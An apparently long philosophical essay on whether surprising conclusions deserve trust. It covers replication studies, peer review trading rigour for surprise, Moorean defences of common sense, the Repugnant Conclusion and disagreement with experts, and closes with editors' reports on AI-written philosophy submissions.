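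An author can also get more tries by sending one paper to several journals. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) describes two experiments which suggest that referees' decisions depend a good deal on luck. In one, researchers changed the authors' names on twelve articles that psychology journals had already accepted and resubmitted them. Most were rejected for serious methodological errors. In the other, a large machine-learning conference gave a sample of submissions to two separate panels, and the organisers estimated that 60 per cent of the decisions were arbitrary, compared with 78 per cent if the panels had chosen at random. When decisions are this variable, resubmitting helps bad papers as well as good ones. It helps less if referees share blind spots or objections, because later referees then tend to repeat the first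 decision.

The strength of the evidence depends on whether the author tries many arguments for one thesis or one argument for each of many theses. Suppose he thinks of ten surprising theses, writes one argument for each, and publishes one that passes. He has tried only one argument for that thesis, so the probability that it is true is 17 per cent, not 5.6. The evidence is much weaker if he chooses a thesis because it will attract attention and then tries arguments until one passes. A larger reward for surprise gives him a reason to keep trying for longer.

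### Trading rigour for surprise

In both calculations the referee judges only the argument. If she also gives credit for surprise, she may accept an argument that she knows to be weaker. Suppose editors rate each paper from 1 to 5 for surprise and from 1 to 5 for rigour, and accept it if the two ratings add up to at least 7. Suppose too that among the submissions every rating is equally common and the two are unrelated, so that surprising papers are on average exactly as rigorous as ordinary ones. The accepted papers look like this:

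| Surprise | Rigour ratings accepted | Mean rigour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | – |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 4, 5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.5 |

Among the accepted papers, the more surprising ones tend to be less rigorous, with a correlation of −0.5. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. Two unrelated qualities become negatively correlated in a group selected for having enough of the two combined. Someone who reads only the journal may wrongly conclude that authors with surprising ideas are careless, though she does have reason to be more suspicious of the journal's most surprising papers.

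The editors accept 40 per cent of submissions under this rule. They could accept the same number by ignoring surprise and taking every paper with a rigour of 4 or 5. That would raise the mean rigour of accepted papers from 4 to 4.5 and make it the same at every level of surprise. Because they add the rigour and surprise ratings instead, they reject some rigorous but unsurprising papers, and three in ten of the papers they accept have a rigour of only 2 or 3.

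The pattern depends on the rule editors use and on the papers submitted. Startling papers may be more rigorous to begin with if their writers expect resistance and prepare for it, which would weaken or reverse the pattern. Editors could also demand more rigour from surprising papers, for example by requiring the rigour rating to be at least as high as the surprise rating. Mean rigour would then rise from 4 at a surprise rating of 3 to 4.5 at a rating of 4 and 5 at a rating of 5. Symons and his critics disagree about which kind of rule philosophy journals follow.

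### Surprising findings in psychology

Psychologists have tested whether surprising published findings hold up less often than others. In the largest early project, reported in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies published in three leading psychology journals in 2008. The teams used the original materials where they could and asked the original researchers to review their plans. Of the original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. If all those effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 replications should have produced a statistically significant result (one that chance alone would seldom produce). Only 35 did, and the average effect was half its original size.

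Members of the project also rated how surprising each original finding was. The more surprising findings replicated less often, with a correlation of −0.244. That is about what you would get if 24 per cent of the more surprising half had replicated and 48 per cent of the less surprising half. The correlation was almost the same when the measure of success was the teams' own judgement of whether they had replicated the finding, but weaker on the other three measures.

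The project's members described these comparisons as exploratory, and surprise was one of many features they examined. The strength of the original evidence was a better predictor of replication than surprise. When chance alone would have produced the original result at most once in a thousand tries, 20 of 32 studies replicated, compared with 2 of 11 when the result had barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Half of the findings in cognitive psychology replicated, but only a quarter of those in social psychology did. If social psychologists also reported more surprising findings, some of the apparent effect of surprise may be due to the field.

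Dougherty and Horne reanalysed the 100 studies and found that only one of four features, surprise, had a fairly strong relation to replication. The other three were the citation counts of the paper and its first author, and the prestige of the first author's institution. But their Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, slightly favoured the hypothesis that surprise made no difference. They treated a value so close to even as uninformative, so the result agrees with the base-rate calculation but gives it little support.

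A newer and broader project suggests the general problem extends well beyond these three journals. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from papers in 54 journals. Replication succeeded for 151 of the claims, or 55 per cent, but thirteen ways of measuring success gave rates from 29 to 75 per cent. The researchers also selected only positive results, so they expected some of the effects to shrink. A study is more likely to report a positive result if luck has exaggerated its effect, and a repetition is unlikely to have the same luck.

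### Citations of findings that fail

In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) looked at how much attention findings received, rather than how surprising they were. They combined 41 psychology papers from the 2015 project with 18 economics papers and 21 papers from *Nature* and *Science* that other teams had tried to replicate. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded, or about 16 more a year. Of the citations they checked that were made after a failed replication, only 12 per cent acknowledged the failure.

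Before the replications, experts bet on which findings would hold up and predicted the results well. The findings they thought least likely to replicate were cited more. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy therefore asked why expert referees had let such papers through. They suggested that referees and editors accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting, which is much like adding a score for surprise to a score for rigour. But they could not test this because they did not see the papers journals had rejected, and they said their results were not evidence about causes.

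The statistician Andrew Gelman criticised the study in a 2024 blog post of the same title, *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*. He noted that the press release used the phrase "153 times more" for what is a difference of 153 citations, not a ratio. He also agreed with a correspondent, Carol Ting, that researchers should not label a paper replicable or nonreplicable based on whether one repetition passed a statistical threshold.

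A reader of Gelman's post thought the result might not be evidence of lower standards. The stranger a finding is, the more likely it is to be an error or a fluke, and the more attention it gets, so failed findings would collect more citations even if referees treated every paper alike. The citation figures fit this base-rate explanation as well as they fit the idea of a trade-off. The experts' bets don't settle the matter either, because they show only that experts can recognise a doubtful finding when asked to bet on it. As referees, they may have had the same doubts and accepted the paper because it was interesting, or they may have assessed its methods without considering how likely the finding was.

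Another reader worried that the replicators might have created a false relation between citations and failure by preferring papers that were either highly cited or likely to fail. But selection of that kind would work like the editors' rule and make highly cited papers look less likely to fail, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found the opposite. They also chose these replication projects because each had taken experimental papers from set journals and years, although the psychology teams could pick from a pool of eligible articles.

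More seriously, other researchers have not found the same gap. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report that it is small and not statistically significant in the full psychology project. Dougherty and Horne examined 190 replications from eight projects and found strong evidence that citations do not predict replication, and *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* draws the same conclusion for psychology. Citations are also only a rough guide to surprise, since researchers cite papers for many reasons.

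Studies also differ somewhat on whether researchers stop citing findings that fail to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change in citations after the failures were published. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared citations before and after the failure for 228 papers that had failed to replicate. They estimated that citations fell by an average of 14 per cent, from about 24 a year to 21, and that the decline grew over time. Other events, such as new criticism of the same work, may have contributed to the decline, and even with it the papers kept most of their citations.

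Dougherty and Horne offer somewhat more direct evidence of a trade-off. In the 2015 project, the more surprising findings tended to appear in journals with higher impact factors (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles), although the relation was weak and the project covered only three journals. In a much larger set of papers, the higher-impact journals published results with slightly weaker statistical support. Dougherty and Horne argue that if these journals publish more novel claims, those claims are less likely to be true at the outset and so need more evidence.

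### How far philosophy resembles psychology

Philosophers cannot collect new data to find out whether an argument works. They publish replies, but someone who replies to an argument examines the same premises as the referee, often with the same training, and may overlook the same mistake. Philosophers also have no agreed list of true and false theses on which to test referees. Their referees may be much better or much worse than the one in the example, and philosophers, unlike psychologists, have no routine way to find out.

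The priors are also in dispute, and Bayes' rule can't settle which are right. A surprising thesis that starts at 20 per cent instead of 5 reaches 50 per cent after the original referee passes a paper defending it, while one that starts at 1 per cent reaches only 4. Psychologists who disagree about a finding can bet on the next experiment, but no experiment would settle a bet about whether the mind is a non-physical thing. Suppose a physicalist gives that view a prior of 5 per cent and a dualist gives it 70. If both trust the referee equally and she passes a new argument for it, the physicalist should now give it 17 per cent and the dualist 90. The physicalist will regard the paper as another clever argument for a falsehood, while the dualist will think it shows that refereeing works.

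A surprising argument can also be valuable when its conclusion is false. The Open Science Collaboration similarly argued that progress in experimental science often begins when a surprising result prompts new investigation, and that a healthy discipline will have many false starts. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* models a science in which researchers mostly replicate the findings that attract interest. Nearly 40 per cent of psychology articles receive five or fewer citations within three years, so it could be wasteful to check every finding thoroughly before knowing whether others will use it. Philosophy journals could likewise publish surprising arguments fairly freely and leave readers to criticise the ones that matter.

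Editors who accept less rigour in return for more surprise will publish more false conclusions based on mistakes that are easy to find, and readers learn very little from those. A reader can value an argument while giving its conclusion a probability of almost zero, but she learns from it only because the mistake is hard to find. Zeno, for example, argued that Achilles can never overtake a tortoise with a head start, because each time he reaches the place where it was, it has moved a little further on. Everybody knows he can overtake it, but it is hard to say exactly where the argument goes wrong, and people learned a good deal about infinity by trying.

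## How much should a clash with intuition count against a conclusion?

Almost everyone who rejects Zeno's conclusion that Achilles can never catch the tortoise does so without first finding the mistake in his argument. Doulas and Welchance, in *Against philosophical proofs against common sense*, give the usual reason, that it is much more certain that things move than that Zeno's premises are true. They think the same is arguably true of philosophical arguments against causation, time, tables, human beings and knowledge. If so, a reader can reject a startling conclusion without finding a flaw in the argument for it. Philosophers disagree about which beliefs are certain enough for this, and about what to do when an argument contradicts a belief that is merely very plausible.

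### Moore's comparison of certainty

Philosophers call this reply a Moorean argument, after the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. In *Four Forms of Scepticism*, Moore considered Bertrand Russell's view that he did not know for certain that the thing in front of him was a pencil. He found four assumptions behind it:

1. He did not know this immediately.
2. It did not follow logically from anything he did know immediately.
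3. If so, his belief must rest on an analogical or inductive argument.
4. Nothing that rests on such an argument is certain knowledge.

Moore answered that he was less certain of any one of these than that he knew it was a pencil.

A valid argument shows that its premises and the denial of its conclusion cannot all be true, but not which of them to give up. Russell can reason from the four assumptions to the conclusion that Moore doesn't know about the pencil, and Moore can reason just as validly from his knowledge of the pencil to the conclusion that at least one assumption is false. David Lewis later used the phrase "Moorean fact" for something we know better than the premises of any philosophical argument against it. In *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision* (2005), Kelly asks when someone may refuse to accept an argument in which she can find no flaw, and when refusing is dogmatic.

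Rinard, in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, argues that Moore's comparison gives no independent reason to side with common sense. If "more certain" means more believable at first sight, the more certain claim can still be the one to reject. It seems obvious that there are more positive whole numbers than positive even numbers, and much less obvious that two sets have the same size exactly when their members pair off one to one. Yet mathematicians keep the pairing principle and reject the claim that seemed obvious, because 1 pairs with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on. If "more certain" means more believable after careful reflection, then a sceptic who has reflected and still finds her premises more believable ought to conclude that she knows nothing about pencils. If it means that common-sense beliefs deserve more confidence, Moore has only restated his position.

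A defender of Moore could settle for the version about reflection. Moore had reflected for years and was still more certain of the pencil, so he could reasonably keep his belief, even though his report gives a sceptic no reason to change hers. Wittgenstein doubted that this certainty was knowledge. Lemos, in *Two Criticisms of the Commonsense Tradition*, quotes Wittgenstein's remark that what Moore claims to know "stands fast" for Moore, because treating it as solid is part of how people doubt and inquire. That would explain why arguments rarely change people's minds about such beliefs, but it would not make the beliefs true.

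Kelly, as Rinard presents him, defends Moore differently. Philosophers often give up a general principle because of a single case. Many gave up the theory that knowledge is justified true belief because of Gettier's case of Smith and the ten coins. The sceptic's principle about knowledge conflicts with thousands of cases, since each of us thinks we know about our hands, the table, the weather and so on. If one case is enough to reject a principle, these are surely enough to reject the sceptic's.

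Rinard imagines a gambler who has judged hundreds of times that a fair coin is due to land tails after a run of heads. In a probability class, he then learns the principle that every toss is equally likely to land either way. He should keep the principle and drop the judgements, because they all come from the same confusion and so deserve little more weight together than one would alone. The sceptic thinks our judgements about knowledge are similar, but she still has to show that they share a confusion. In the gambler's case, anyone can show this by tossing a coin.

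Most counterintuitive conclusions do not conflict with anything as certain as the pencil's existence. McPherson, in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, examines the same style of reply in ethics, where the main target is error theory, the view that all claims such as "torture is wrong" are false. The reply is strongest there when it defends a belief about torture. Someone who used it to defend the belief that employers must pay a living wage would have to compare that belief with the premises of the opposing argument, and might well be surer of the premises.

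### Undetected mistakes and theories nobody lives by

Thomas Nagel goes further than Moore and recommends, in the preface to *Mortal Questions* (1979), trusting intuition over arguments in philosophy generally. He writes that if there is a knockdown argument for an intuitively unacceptable conclusion, we should assume that the argument probably has a flaw, even if we cannot find it. He allows that we may instead have misidentified the source of the intuition. For example, a reader might find a conclusion about killing unacceptable because she wrongly thinks it would permit murder for profit.

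Nagel must assume that people often miss mistakes in philosophical arguments, and that they are less often wrong about what strikes them as unacceptable. Zeno's paradox supports the first assumption, since mathematicians took more than two thousand years to develop a rigorous theory of infinite sums. *Knockdown Arguments* (2014) discusses a claim by Lewis and Peter van Inwagen that philosophy contains no knockdown arguments. If they are right, any philosophical argument that looks like one is weaker than it looks, which also supports the first assumption.

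The assumption about intuitions is harder to defend as a general rule. People found it natural that heavy stones fall faster than light ones until Galileo imagined tying the two together. If they did, the light stone should slow the heavy one, yet the pair weighs more than the heavy stone alone and so should fall faster. Someone following Nagel's advice would have suspected a flaw in Galileo's argument. Nagel's "probably" allows for exceptions, but his advice does not help anyone recognise them. It works best where surprising conclusions are usually false, since even a convincing argument may then leave a conclusion improbable.

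Nagel also thought that philosophy has to produce or destroy belief in order to create understanding, and that belief should be involuntary. On this view, a reader who comes away from an argument with a consistent set of things to say, none of which she believes, has not understood anything new. Dublin Review of Books' *Problems Problems* reports that many professional philosophers regarded Nagel's outlook as close to heresy because it seems to favour intuition over argument and to hold up progress. But Nagel thought an unconvinced reader still had work to do. He suspected that the deepest problems have no solution, and that people gain what insight they can by working out why each attempted solution fails.

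In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), C. D. Broad, a colleague of Moore's at Cambridge, called a theory "silly" if one may hold it while talking or writing professionally, but only an inmate of a lunatic asylum would carry it into daily life. His main example was strict behaviourism, which leaves no room for thoughts and feelings over and above behaviour. He did not think its supporters were silly, because in his view only very acute and learned men could have come up with anything so odd. This is close to Descartes's remark that strange conclusions require ingenuity.

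Broad's test rightly catches some theses. Someone who argues that every promise is a lie presumably still expects his friends to turn up when they have promised to. But the inability to live by a theory may reflect human psychology more than a flaw in the theory. Hume reported that his sceptical doubts looked cold and strained after dinner and a game of backgammon, and he took this as evidence of nature's power over belief, not as an answer to the doubts. Many startling theories also pass the test easily. For example, a metaphysician can think that there are no tables, only particles arranged in the shape of tables, and still use tables as everyone else does.

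### Lewis on the price of a theory

Leiter Reports' *So what the heck is “metaphysics”?* (2012) quotes an interview in which the metaphysician Kit Fine calls common sense the data of philosophy. Fine thinks philosophers should no more ignore it than scientists should ignore observations, and that a departure from it usually indicates a mistake. He suspects that philosophers who deny that there are chairs or numbers have misunderstood the question. But the comparison leaves some room to revise common sense, since scientists sometimes discard an observation that conflicts with a good theory.

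In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), Lewis admitted that people met his modal realism, the view that other possible worlds are as real as ours, with an incredulous stare, and that he had no answer to it. He agreed that the theory conflicts, to an extreme extent, with what people firmly believe about what exists. He counted this as a serious mark against the theory but thought its benefits outweighed it. Accepting the other worlds would let philosophers explain possibility, necessity, properties and much else with very few basic notions, much as mathematicians accept an enormous universe of sets because it is so useful.

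This reasoning assumes that every developed theory has some drawbacks, that conflict with common sense is one drawback among others, and that enough theoretical benefit can outweigh it. The third assumption is the weakest. A theory can be convenient and false, and Nagel flatly denied that simplicity or elegance is ever a reason to think a philosophical theory true. Lewis could reply that scientists choose between theories on much the same grounds. Even so, nobody has a common scale for weighing a tidy account of possibility against a commitment to the existence of infinitely many talking donkeys. Two careful philosophers can therefore agree on a theory's benefits and drawbacks but disagree about which are greater.

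Lewis gave weight to common sense, and Rinard lists him among her opponents. She quotes his remark in *Counterfactuals* (1973) that it is not the business of philosophy to undermine or justify people's existing opinions "to any great extent". His reason was that theorists of limited powers do better to change their opinions gradually than to start afresh, not that ordinary people have a special faculty for knowing the truth.

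Gilbert Harman turned a similar policy into an argument against scepticism. He said that a person who finds a contradiction among her beliefs should make the smallest change that leaves her with a simple and coherent set. Giving up one of the sceptic's premises is a much smaller change than giving up everything she thinks she knows about the world. Rinard objects that the beliefs that depend on a claim are irrelevant to whether one should keep it. Suppose a shopkeeper has misread her bank balance and made a hundred plans based on the wrong figure. The plans make the correction more painful, but they are not evidence that she read the balance correctly.

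### Rinard's argument from science

Most defenders of common sense agree that science can overturn it. People once thought that the Earth stood still, and astronomers showed that they were wrong. Rinard's own argument begins from this concession:

1. Scientists can give people good reason to abandon a common-sense belief.
2. If scientists can do this, philosophers can do it too.
3. So philosophers can also give people good reason to abandon such a belief.

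Her opponents reject the second premise. They say that scientists make observations, whereas philosophers have only abstract principles, which are never as certain as the ordinary beliefs philosophers attack. Rinard replies that scientists need abstract principles too, and her main example is special relativity. Most people assume that if Joe's piano recital and Sarah's baseball game happened at the same time, they did so for every observer. According to special relativity, they may be simultaneous in one frame of reference and not in another, and no frame is more correct than the rest. According to a rival neo-Lorentzian theory, one frame is privileged, and events are truly simultaneous only if they are simultaneous in that frame. The two theories have the same observable consequences, so no experiment can decide between them.

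Physicists prefer special relativity because it is simpler. They are therefore more confident that simpler theories are preferable than that simultaneity is absolute, and the preference for simplicity is a philosophical principle. If one philosophical principle can outweigh a common-sense belief, an argument made up entirely of such principles might too. Rinard thinks the pattern is general, because someone determined to keep a common-sense belief can nearly always construct a rival theory that fits the same data.

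A critic could answer that bridges and laptops give us reason to trust scientists' assumptions, and that philosophers have no such record. Rinard imagines that the first scientist ever collected the evidence for special relativity. That scientist would have no record of success, but could still reasonably prefer the simpler theory. In *Common Sense as Evidence* (2008), Kelly holds that the most advanced sciences work under better epistemic conditions than metaphysics does, so their theories typically deserve more credence. But he puts little weight on this and looks for a deeper reason why science is better placed to challenge common sense.

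Others might say that beliefs about simultaneity were never as central to common sense as the belief that one has hands. Rinard responds with the case of a patient who donates his hands to make a cancer drug. His doctors tell him that he will receive replacements that look and feel exactly like the originals, so when he wakes up with what feel like normal hands, he ought to believe they are fake. To believe this, he needs another philosophical assumption, that the doctors' story explains his evidence better than a conspiracy among them would. The example shows that evidence can overturn the belief that one has hands, but the patient has been told something specific about his own body, and the sceptic offers no evidence of that kind.

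An argument can also be weaker than its weakest premise, although Rinard says it is only as strong as that premise. Suppose a reader is 85 per cent sure of a common-sense belief and 90 per cent sure of each of three philosophical premises, and at first treats all four claims as independent. The probability that all three premises are true is then only 73 per cent. Now she learns that the four claims cannot all be true. When she rules out that case and rescales the remaining probabilities, the common-sense belief falls to about 61 per cent, so it is still more likely true than false, even though she was surer of every premise than of the belief. If the belief had conflicted with just one of the premises, it would have fallen to about 36 per cent.

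Rinard's conclusion is consistent with this, since she claims only that philosophy can overturn common sense. Her argument does show that it is wrong to dismiss a philosophical argument unread because its conclusion is strange. It gives much less support to any particular argument with a strange conclusion, and she herself thinks it irrational to accept the argument for scepticism about the external world.

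Kelly's later work suggests how someone can take arguments seriously without always giving in to them. *Following the Argument Where It Leads* (2011), as PhilArchive summarises it, examines Socrates's advice to follow the argument and proposes that doing so involves "a kind of modalized reasonableness". "Modalized" means that it matters how a person would respond in other possible situations as well as in the actual one. Someone who rejects Zeno's argument might still be following the argument in this sense if a better argument would have changed her mind. Someone who would have kept her view whatever anyone said would not be, even if the view happened to be right. The proposal separates Moore's reply from stubbornness, but applying it requires already knowing what a reasonable response is, including how much an intuition should count.

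### Schwitzgebel on inconsistent common sense

All these philosophers assume that a theory could in principle agree with common sense. Schwitzgebel thinks that in large parts of metaphysics no theory can. In *Question* he argues that our common sense about fundamental issues is probably inconsistent. If it is, any well-developed theory will contradict something that seems obvious, because the theory has to be consistent.

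For example, many people find it natural to believe three things that cannot all be true: thoughts are not physical, a thought can make an arm move, and only physical things can move physical things. Materialists deny that thoughts are not physical, and dualists who think that minds act on bodies deny that only physical things can move physical things. Others deny that thoughts move anything. Each school regards the beliefs it keeps as common sense and uses them against the others, which is why Schwitzgebel expects such debates to continue for the foreseeable future.

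Eric Schwitzgebel calls a position "crazy" if it is contrary to common sense and the evidence doesn't compel us to believe it. In *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind* he argues that something crazy must be true about the mind. He supports the claim that the truth is strange by arguing that common sense is inconsistent. He also argues that no particular strange theory is compelling, because equally good philosophers disagree, they have no method for settling their disputes, and theories of mind depend on doubtful claims about the universe as a whole. A theory can stop being crazy, however. In *Is Crazyism Obvious* (2013) he gives the example of the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, which was crazy when Copernicus proposed it, became merely bizarre around the time of Kepler, as the evidence improved, and is now neither.

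The argument depends mainly on the premise that common sense is inconsistent, which Schwitzgebel claims only is probable. In *Philosophical Proofs Against Common Sense*, Frances offers what he regards as a proof that one set of common-sense beliefs is inconsistent. Anyone with less than one cent is not rich. If anyone with less than one cent is not rich, then anyone with less than two cents is not rich, and so on, a cent at a time, up to a trillion dollars. These claims imply that nobody with less than a trillion dollars is rich, which is absurd. Each step seems like common sense, but the starting point, the steps and the denial of the absurd result cannot all be true. Doulas and Welchance reply that some of the middle steps are not common sense, because philosophers do not all give them a high probability.

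Even if the proof works, it need not make anyone much less confident in any particular common-sense belief. If a set of claims cannot all be true, the probabilities that each is false must add up to at least 1. If there are three claims, at least one must have a one-in-three chance or more of being false, but if there are a hundred trillion, each could have only a one-in-a-hundred-trillion chance. The effect on our confidence therefore depends a good deal on whether the inconsistency in common sense involves a few beliefs or a great many, and a philosopher who wants to give up a particular belief needs a further reason to think that one is false.

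When a reader of his post suggested that absurdity is no argument against a proposition, Schwitzgebel replied that seeming absurdity is a strong consideration against a view. In his view, it cannot be decisive in fundamental metaphysics, because every live possibility there seems absurd in some way, but a view that has many absurdities without sufficient motivation is normally a worse choice than one that keeps them to a minimum.

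On this account, a reader should compare a strange thesis with its rivals. If every theory of the mind clashes with common sense about equally badly, the clash is no reason to prefer one theory to another. But a clash counts heavily against a thesis when a rival avoids it altogether. For example, the thesis that every promise is a lie has a rival, that some promises are lies and most are not, which is consistent and doesn't require people to give up anything they believe. Saying that reality is strange is therefore not an adequate defence of the thesis.

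### The Repugnant Conclusion

Population ethics compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Philosophers in this field have found a conflict simple enough to set out in full. Huemer complains that great philosophers defend bizarre conclusions, but his *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) also defends a startling one. The example below follows the form of his argument with smaller numbers. A welfare level of 0 means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and a level of 1 means a life barely worth living.

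| Population | People and welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 at 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| A+ | 100 at 11 and 100 at 1 | 1,200 | 6 |
| B | 200 at 7 | 1,400 | 7 |

A+ seems better than A. Everyone who exists in A is better off in A+, and the extra hundred people have lives worth living, so no one seems to have grounds for complaint. B seems better than A+. It contains the same 200 people, but the better-off half lose 4 each and the worse-off half gain 6 each. The total and the average both rise, and the inequality disappears. "Better than" also seems to be transitive, meaning that if B is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then B is better than A.

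Repeating the process raises the 200 people in B from 7 to 7.7, adds 200 more at 0.7, and then levels everyone at 4.9. Each round doubles the population and cuts average welfare by 30 per cent. After ten rounds there are 102,400 people at about 0.28, and after twenty there are about 105 million at about 0.008. If A had contained ten billion people, the twentieth round would produce about ten quadrillion, all with lives barely worth living. By transitivity, this population is better than ten billion people at level 10. Derek Parfit, who drew attention to the problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), named this result the Repugnant Conclusion.

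So the following four claims are inconsistent, although each is plausible:

1. **Benign addition.** An outcome is better if everyone who already exists gains and the only other change is the addition of people with lives worth living.
2. **Levelling up and down.** If two outcomes contain the same people, the one with a higher total, a higher average and more equality is better.
3. **Transitivity.** If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z.
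4. **Quality.** No population of people with lives barely worth living, however large, is better than ten billion people with excellent lives.

Since the chances of falsehood must add up to at least 1, nobody can coherently be more than 75 per cent sure of each of the four claims. Huemer and the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö give up the claim about quality. Anyone who ranks populations by total welfare has to give it up too, because the total grows by 40 per cent in every round.

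Others reject benign addition. Someone who ranks populations by average welfare will say that A+ is much worse than A, even though everyone in A would gain from the change. Critical-level theorists count a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some positive level. Suppose the level is 3, and we value a population by subtracting 3 from each person's welfare and adding up the results. A then scores 700, A+ scores 600 and B scores 800. The next round scores only 760, so the slide stops at B. But adding one person at −1, whose life is worse than nothing, lowers the score by 4, while adding three people at 1 lowers it by 6. So the theory implies that it can be better to create one person who suffers than three whose lives are worth living. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called this the Sadistic Conclusion.

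Parfit himself considered giving up the claim about levelling. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986), he suggested that losing the best things in life might be a change for the worse even if it brought people a great net benefit. As quality of life fell, people would at some point lose Mozart and have only muzak. It is hard to say at what point, since the steps can be small and the worse-off always gain more than the better-off lose.

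Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have argued against transitivity. Temkin thinks the considerations that matter in comparing A with B may differ from those that matter in comparing either with A+. This preserves all the judgements about pairs, but a person who prefers A+ to A, B to A+ and A to B will pay a little for each exchange and end up back where she started, with less money.

Whichever claim a philosopher rejects, she ends up with a conclusion that would startle most people, so she cannot dismiss Huemer's view merely because it is startling. In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists made a related point in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, by Zuber, Venkatesh, Tännsjö and colleagues. They agreed that implying the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to show that a theory is inadequate, and that avoiding it should no longer be the central goal of research in population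 ethics. The signatories included Tännsjö, who accepts the conclusion, and Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber, who had developed a theory that avoids it. Because people chose whether to sign, the statement doesn't show how widely the field shares these views. It also leaves open whether the Repugnant Conclusion is true, and the signatories could still count it against a theory that implies it.

### Disagreeing with better-informed people

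A reader who rejects a startling conclusion is often disagreeing with people who know more about the subject than she does. In *Philosophical Renegades*, Frances begins with someone who learned at school that Jupiter has fewer than ten moons. Thirty years later she hears that a large share of astronomers now believe it has more than two hundred. She has no evidence that the astronomers don't also have, but two hundred moons seems absurd to her, so she decides they must have made a mistake. Even if she were right, Frances says, she would not know that Jupiter has fewer than ten moons.

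Frances imagines that 45 per cent of the philosophers who have thoroughly studied the question conclude that non-living things with parts do not exist, so there are no baseballs, only particles arranged like baseballs. Another 45 per cent disagree, and the rest are undecided. A philosopher who specialises in something else has four baseballs in the boot of her car and knows how opinion is divided. She admits that the specialists who deny baseballs are cleverer and better informed about this than she is, and that they have considered all her evidence, but she still believes in baseballs. Frances calls such a person a renegade, and argues that there is something seriously wrong with her keeping the belief.

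Frances's reasoning depends on evidence about evidence. If Sherlock Holmes investigates a murder thoroughly and announces that the butler did it, Homer, who has heard none of the details, has excellent evidence that Holmes has excellent evidence. Similarly, the specialists' opinion gives the renegade strong evidence that there is a good argument against baseballs, or that she has underrated one she already knows. Frances accepts that she might still know that there are baseballs. If she does, he says, then many amateurs also know that popular theories in metaphysics, metaethics and the philosophy of language are false, even though the arguments for those theories are as good as most in philosophy. In that case, he thinks philosophers should give up most of those theories.

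The renegade's best defence comes from Frances's own example. If Homer is the butler and remembers spending the evening elsewhere, he should accept that Holmes has strong evidence against him and still believe in his own innocence, because his memory is stronger evidence. A defender of Moore will say that we are in Homer's position about baseballs and hands. Frances adds that Homer would have to reconsider if Holmes showed that his memory was very bad. The defence is therefore only as good as the source of the belief, which makes it fairly good for beliefs about things people see and handle every day but much weaker for intuitions about populations of ten quadrillion.

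It also matters whether the specialists are biased. Frances considers an atheist who admires Christian philosophers' work on the Trinity. She need not defer to them about it if she thinks they are more biased than she is on religious matters. A similar doubt can arise about metaphysicians, since a person who finds it ridiculous to claim that baseballs don't exist is unlikely to spend ten years studying the claim, and those who do may have been sympathetic to it from the start. Frances requires that the specialists be no more biased than the renegade, but the renegade may find it hard to tell whether they meet this condition.

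The number of dissenting experts also matters. In the astronomical case, Frances thinks that the amateur could still know the number of moons if only a couple of astronomers dissented and the others had considered their evidence and rejected it. Many of the most startling theses in philosophy have about that much support. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, roughly four fifths of the philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards the view that there is an external world and that we can know about it, while about one in twenty favoured scepticism.

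In *Is it Rational to Reject Expert Consensus?*, Frances applies the same standard to people who defend unpopular theses. He notes that philosophers usually know when their views are controversial, and that most of them do not claim to be better than their colleagues at finding the truth. He concludes that in many real cases their controversial beliefs are irrational. A metaphysician who denies that there are baseballs may know far more about the question than her readers. But if most other specialists have studied her argument and remain unconvinced, she has the same reason to doubt herself as the amateur did about Jupiter.

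## What do language models write when asked for original philosophy?

A language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue it plausibly, can write a defence of the claim that baseballs don't exist in under a minute. A metaphysician who makes that claim has usually spent years on the argument. The model can also defend almost any other thesis a user names, or supply the thesis itself. Many people have asked models for original philosophy, but nobody seems to have published a controlled study of the results. The available evidence consists of a few editors' experience, a collection of rated arguments, and experiments on related tasks such as writing metaphors and proposing research projects.

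### Philosophy that models have already written

Philosophy editors have begun to receive papers they suspect a model wrote. In the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), the philosopher Kenny Easwaran said that as an editor he had suspected about a dozen submissions of being AI-written and found only one promising enough to send to a referee. Some of the papers carefully set up a formal system but never used it, and others announced an argument but never gave it. Daniel Greco, who has seen such papers as both an editor and a referee, described ones that "go on for pages saying very little".

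Neither of them complained about startling conclusions. According to Easwaran, about half of the papers defend the same thesis, that built-in limitations prevent AI systems from knowing anything or giving testimony. Many readers already believed that. He also said that these papers often contained an interesting idea, which he would like to see someone write up properly. In his sample, at least, the usual problem was a missing argument rather than an outrageous claim.

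The sample is small, and editors can only count the papers they recognize as machine-written. Easwaran thinks that if a paper makes a point and argues for it throughout, a human being is almost certainly thinking about the project. An editor who sorts papers this way will never record a good one as machine-written. We also don't know what the authors asked the models to do. Some may have wanted an original thesis, and others only help with their English.

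The blogger Bentham's Bulldog rates the models more highly in *Can AI do philosophy?*, judging their answers to philosophical questions worse than those of doctoral students but better than those of most undergraduates. This is one reader's impression, and a competent undergraduate answer need not contain anything new.

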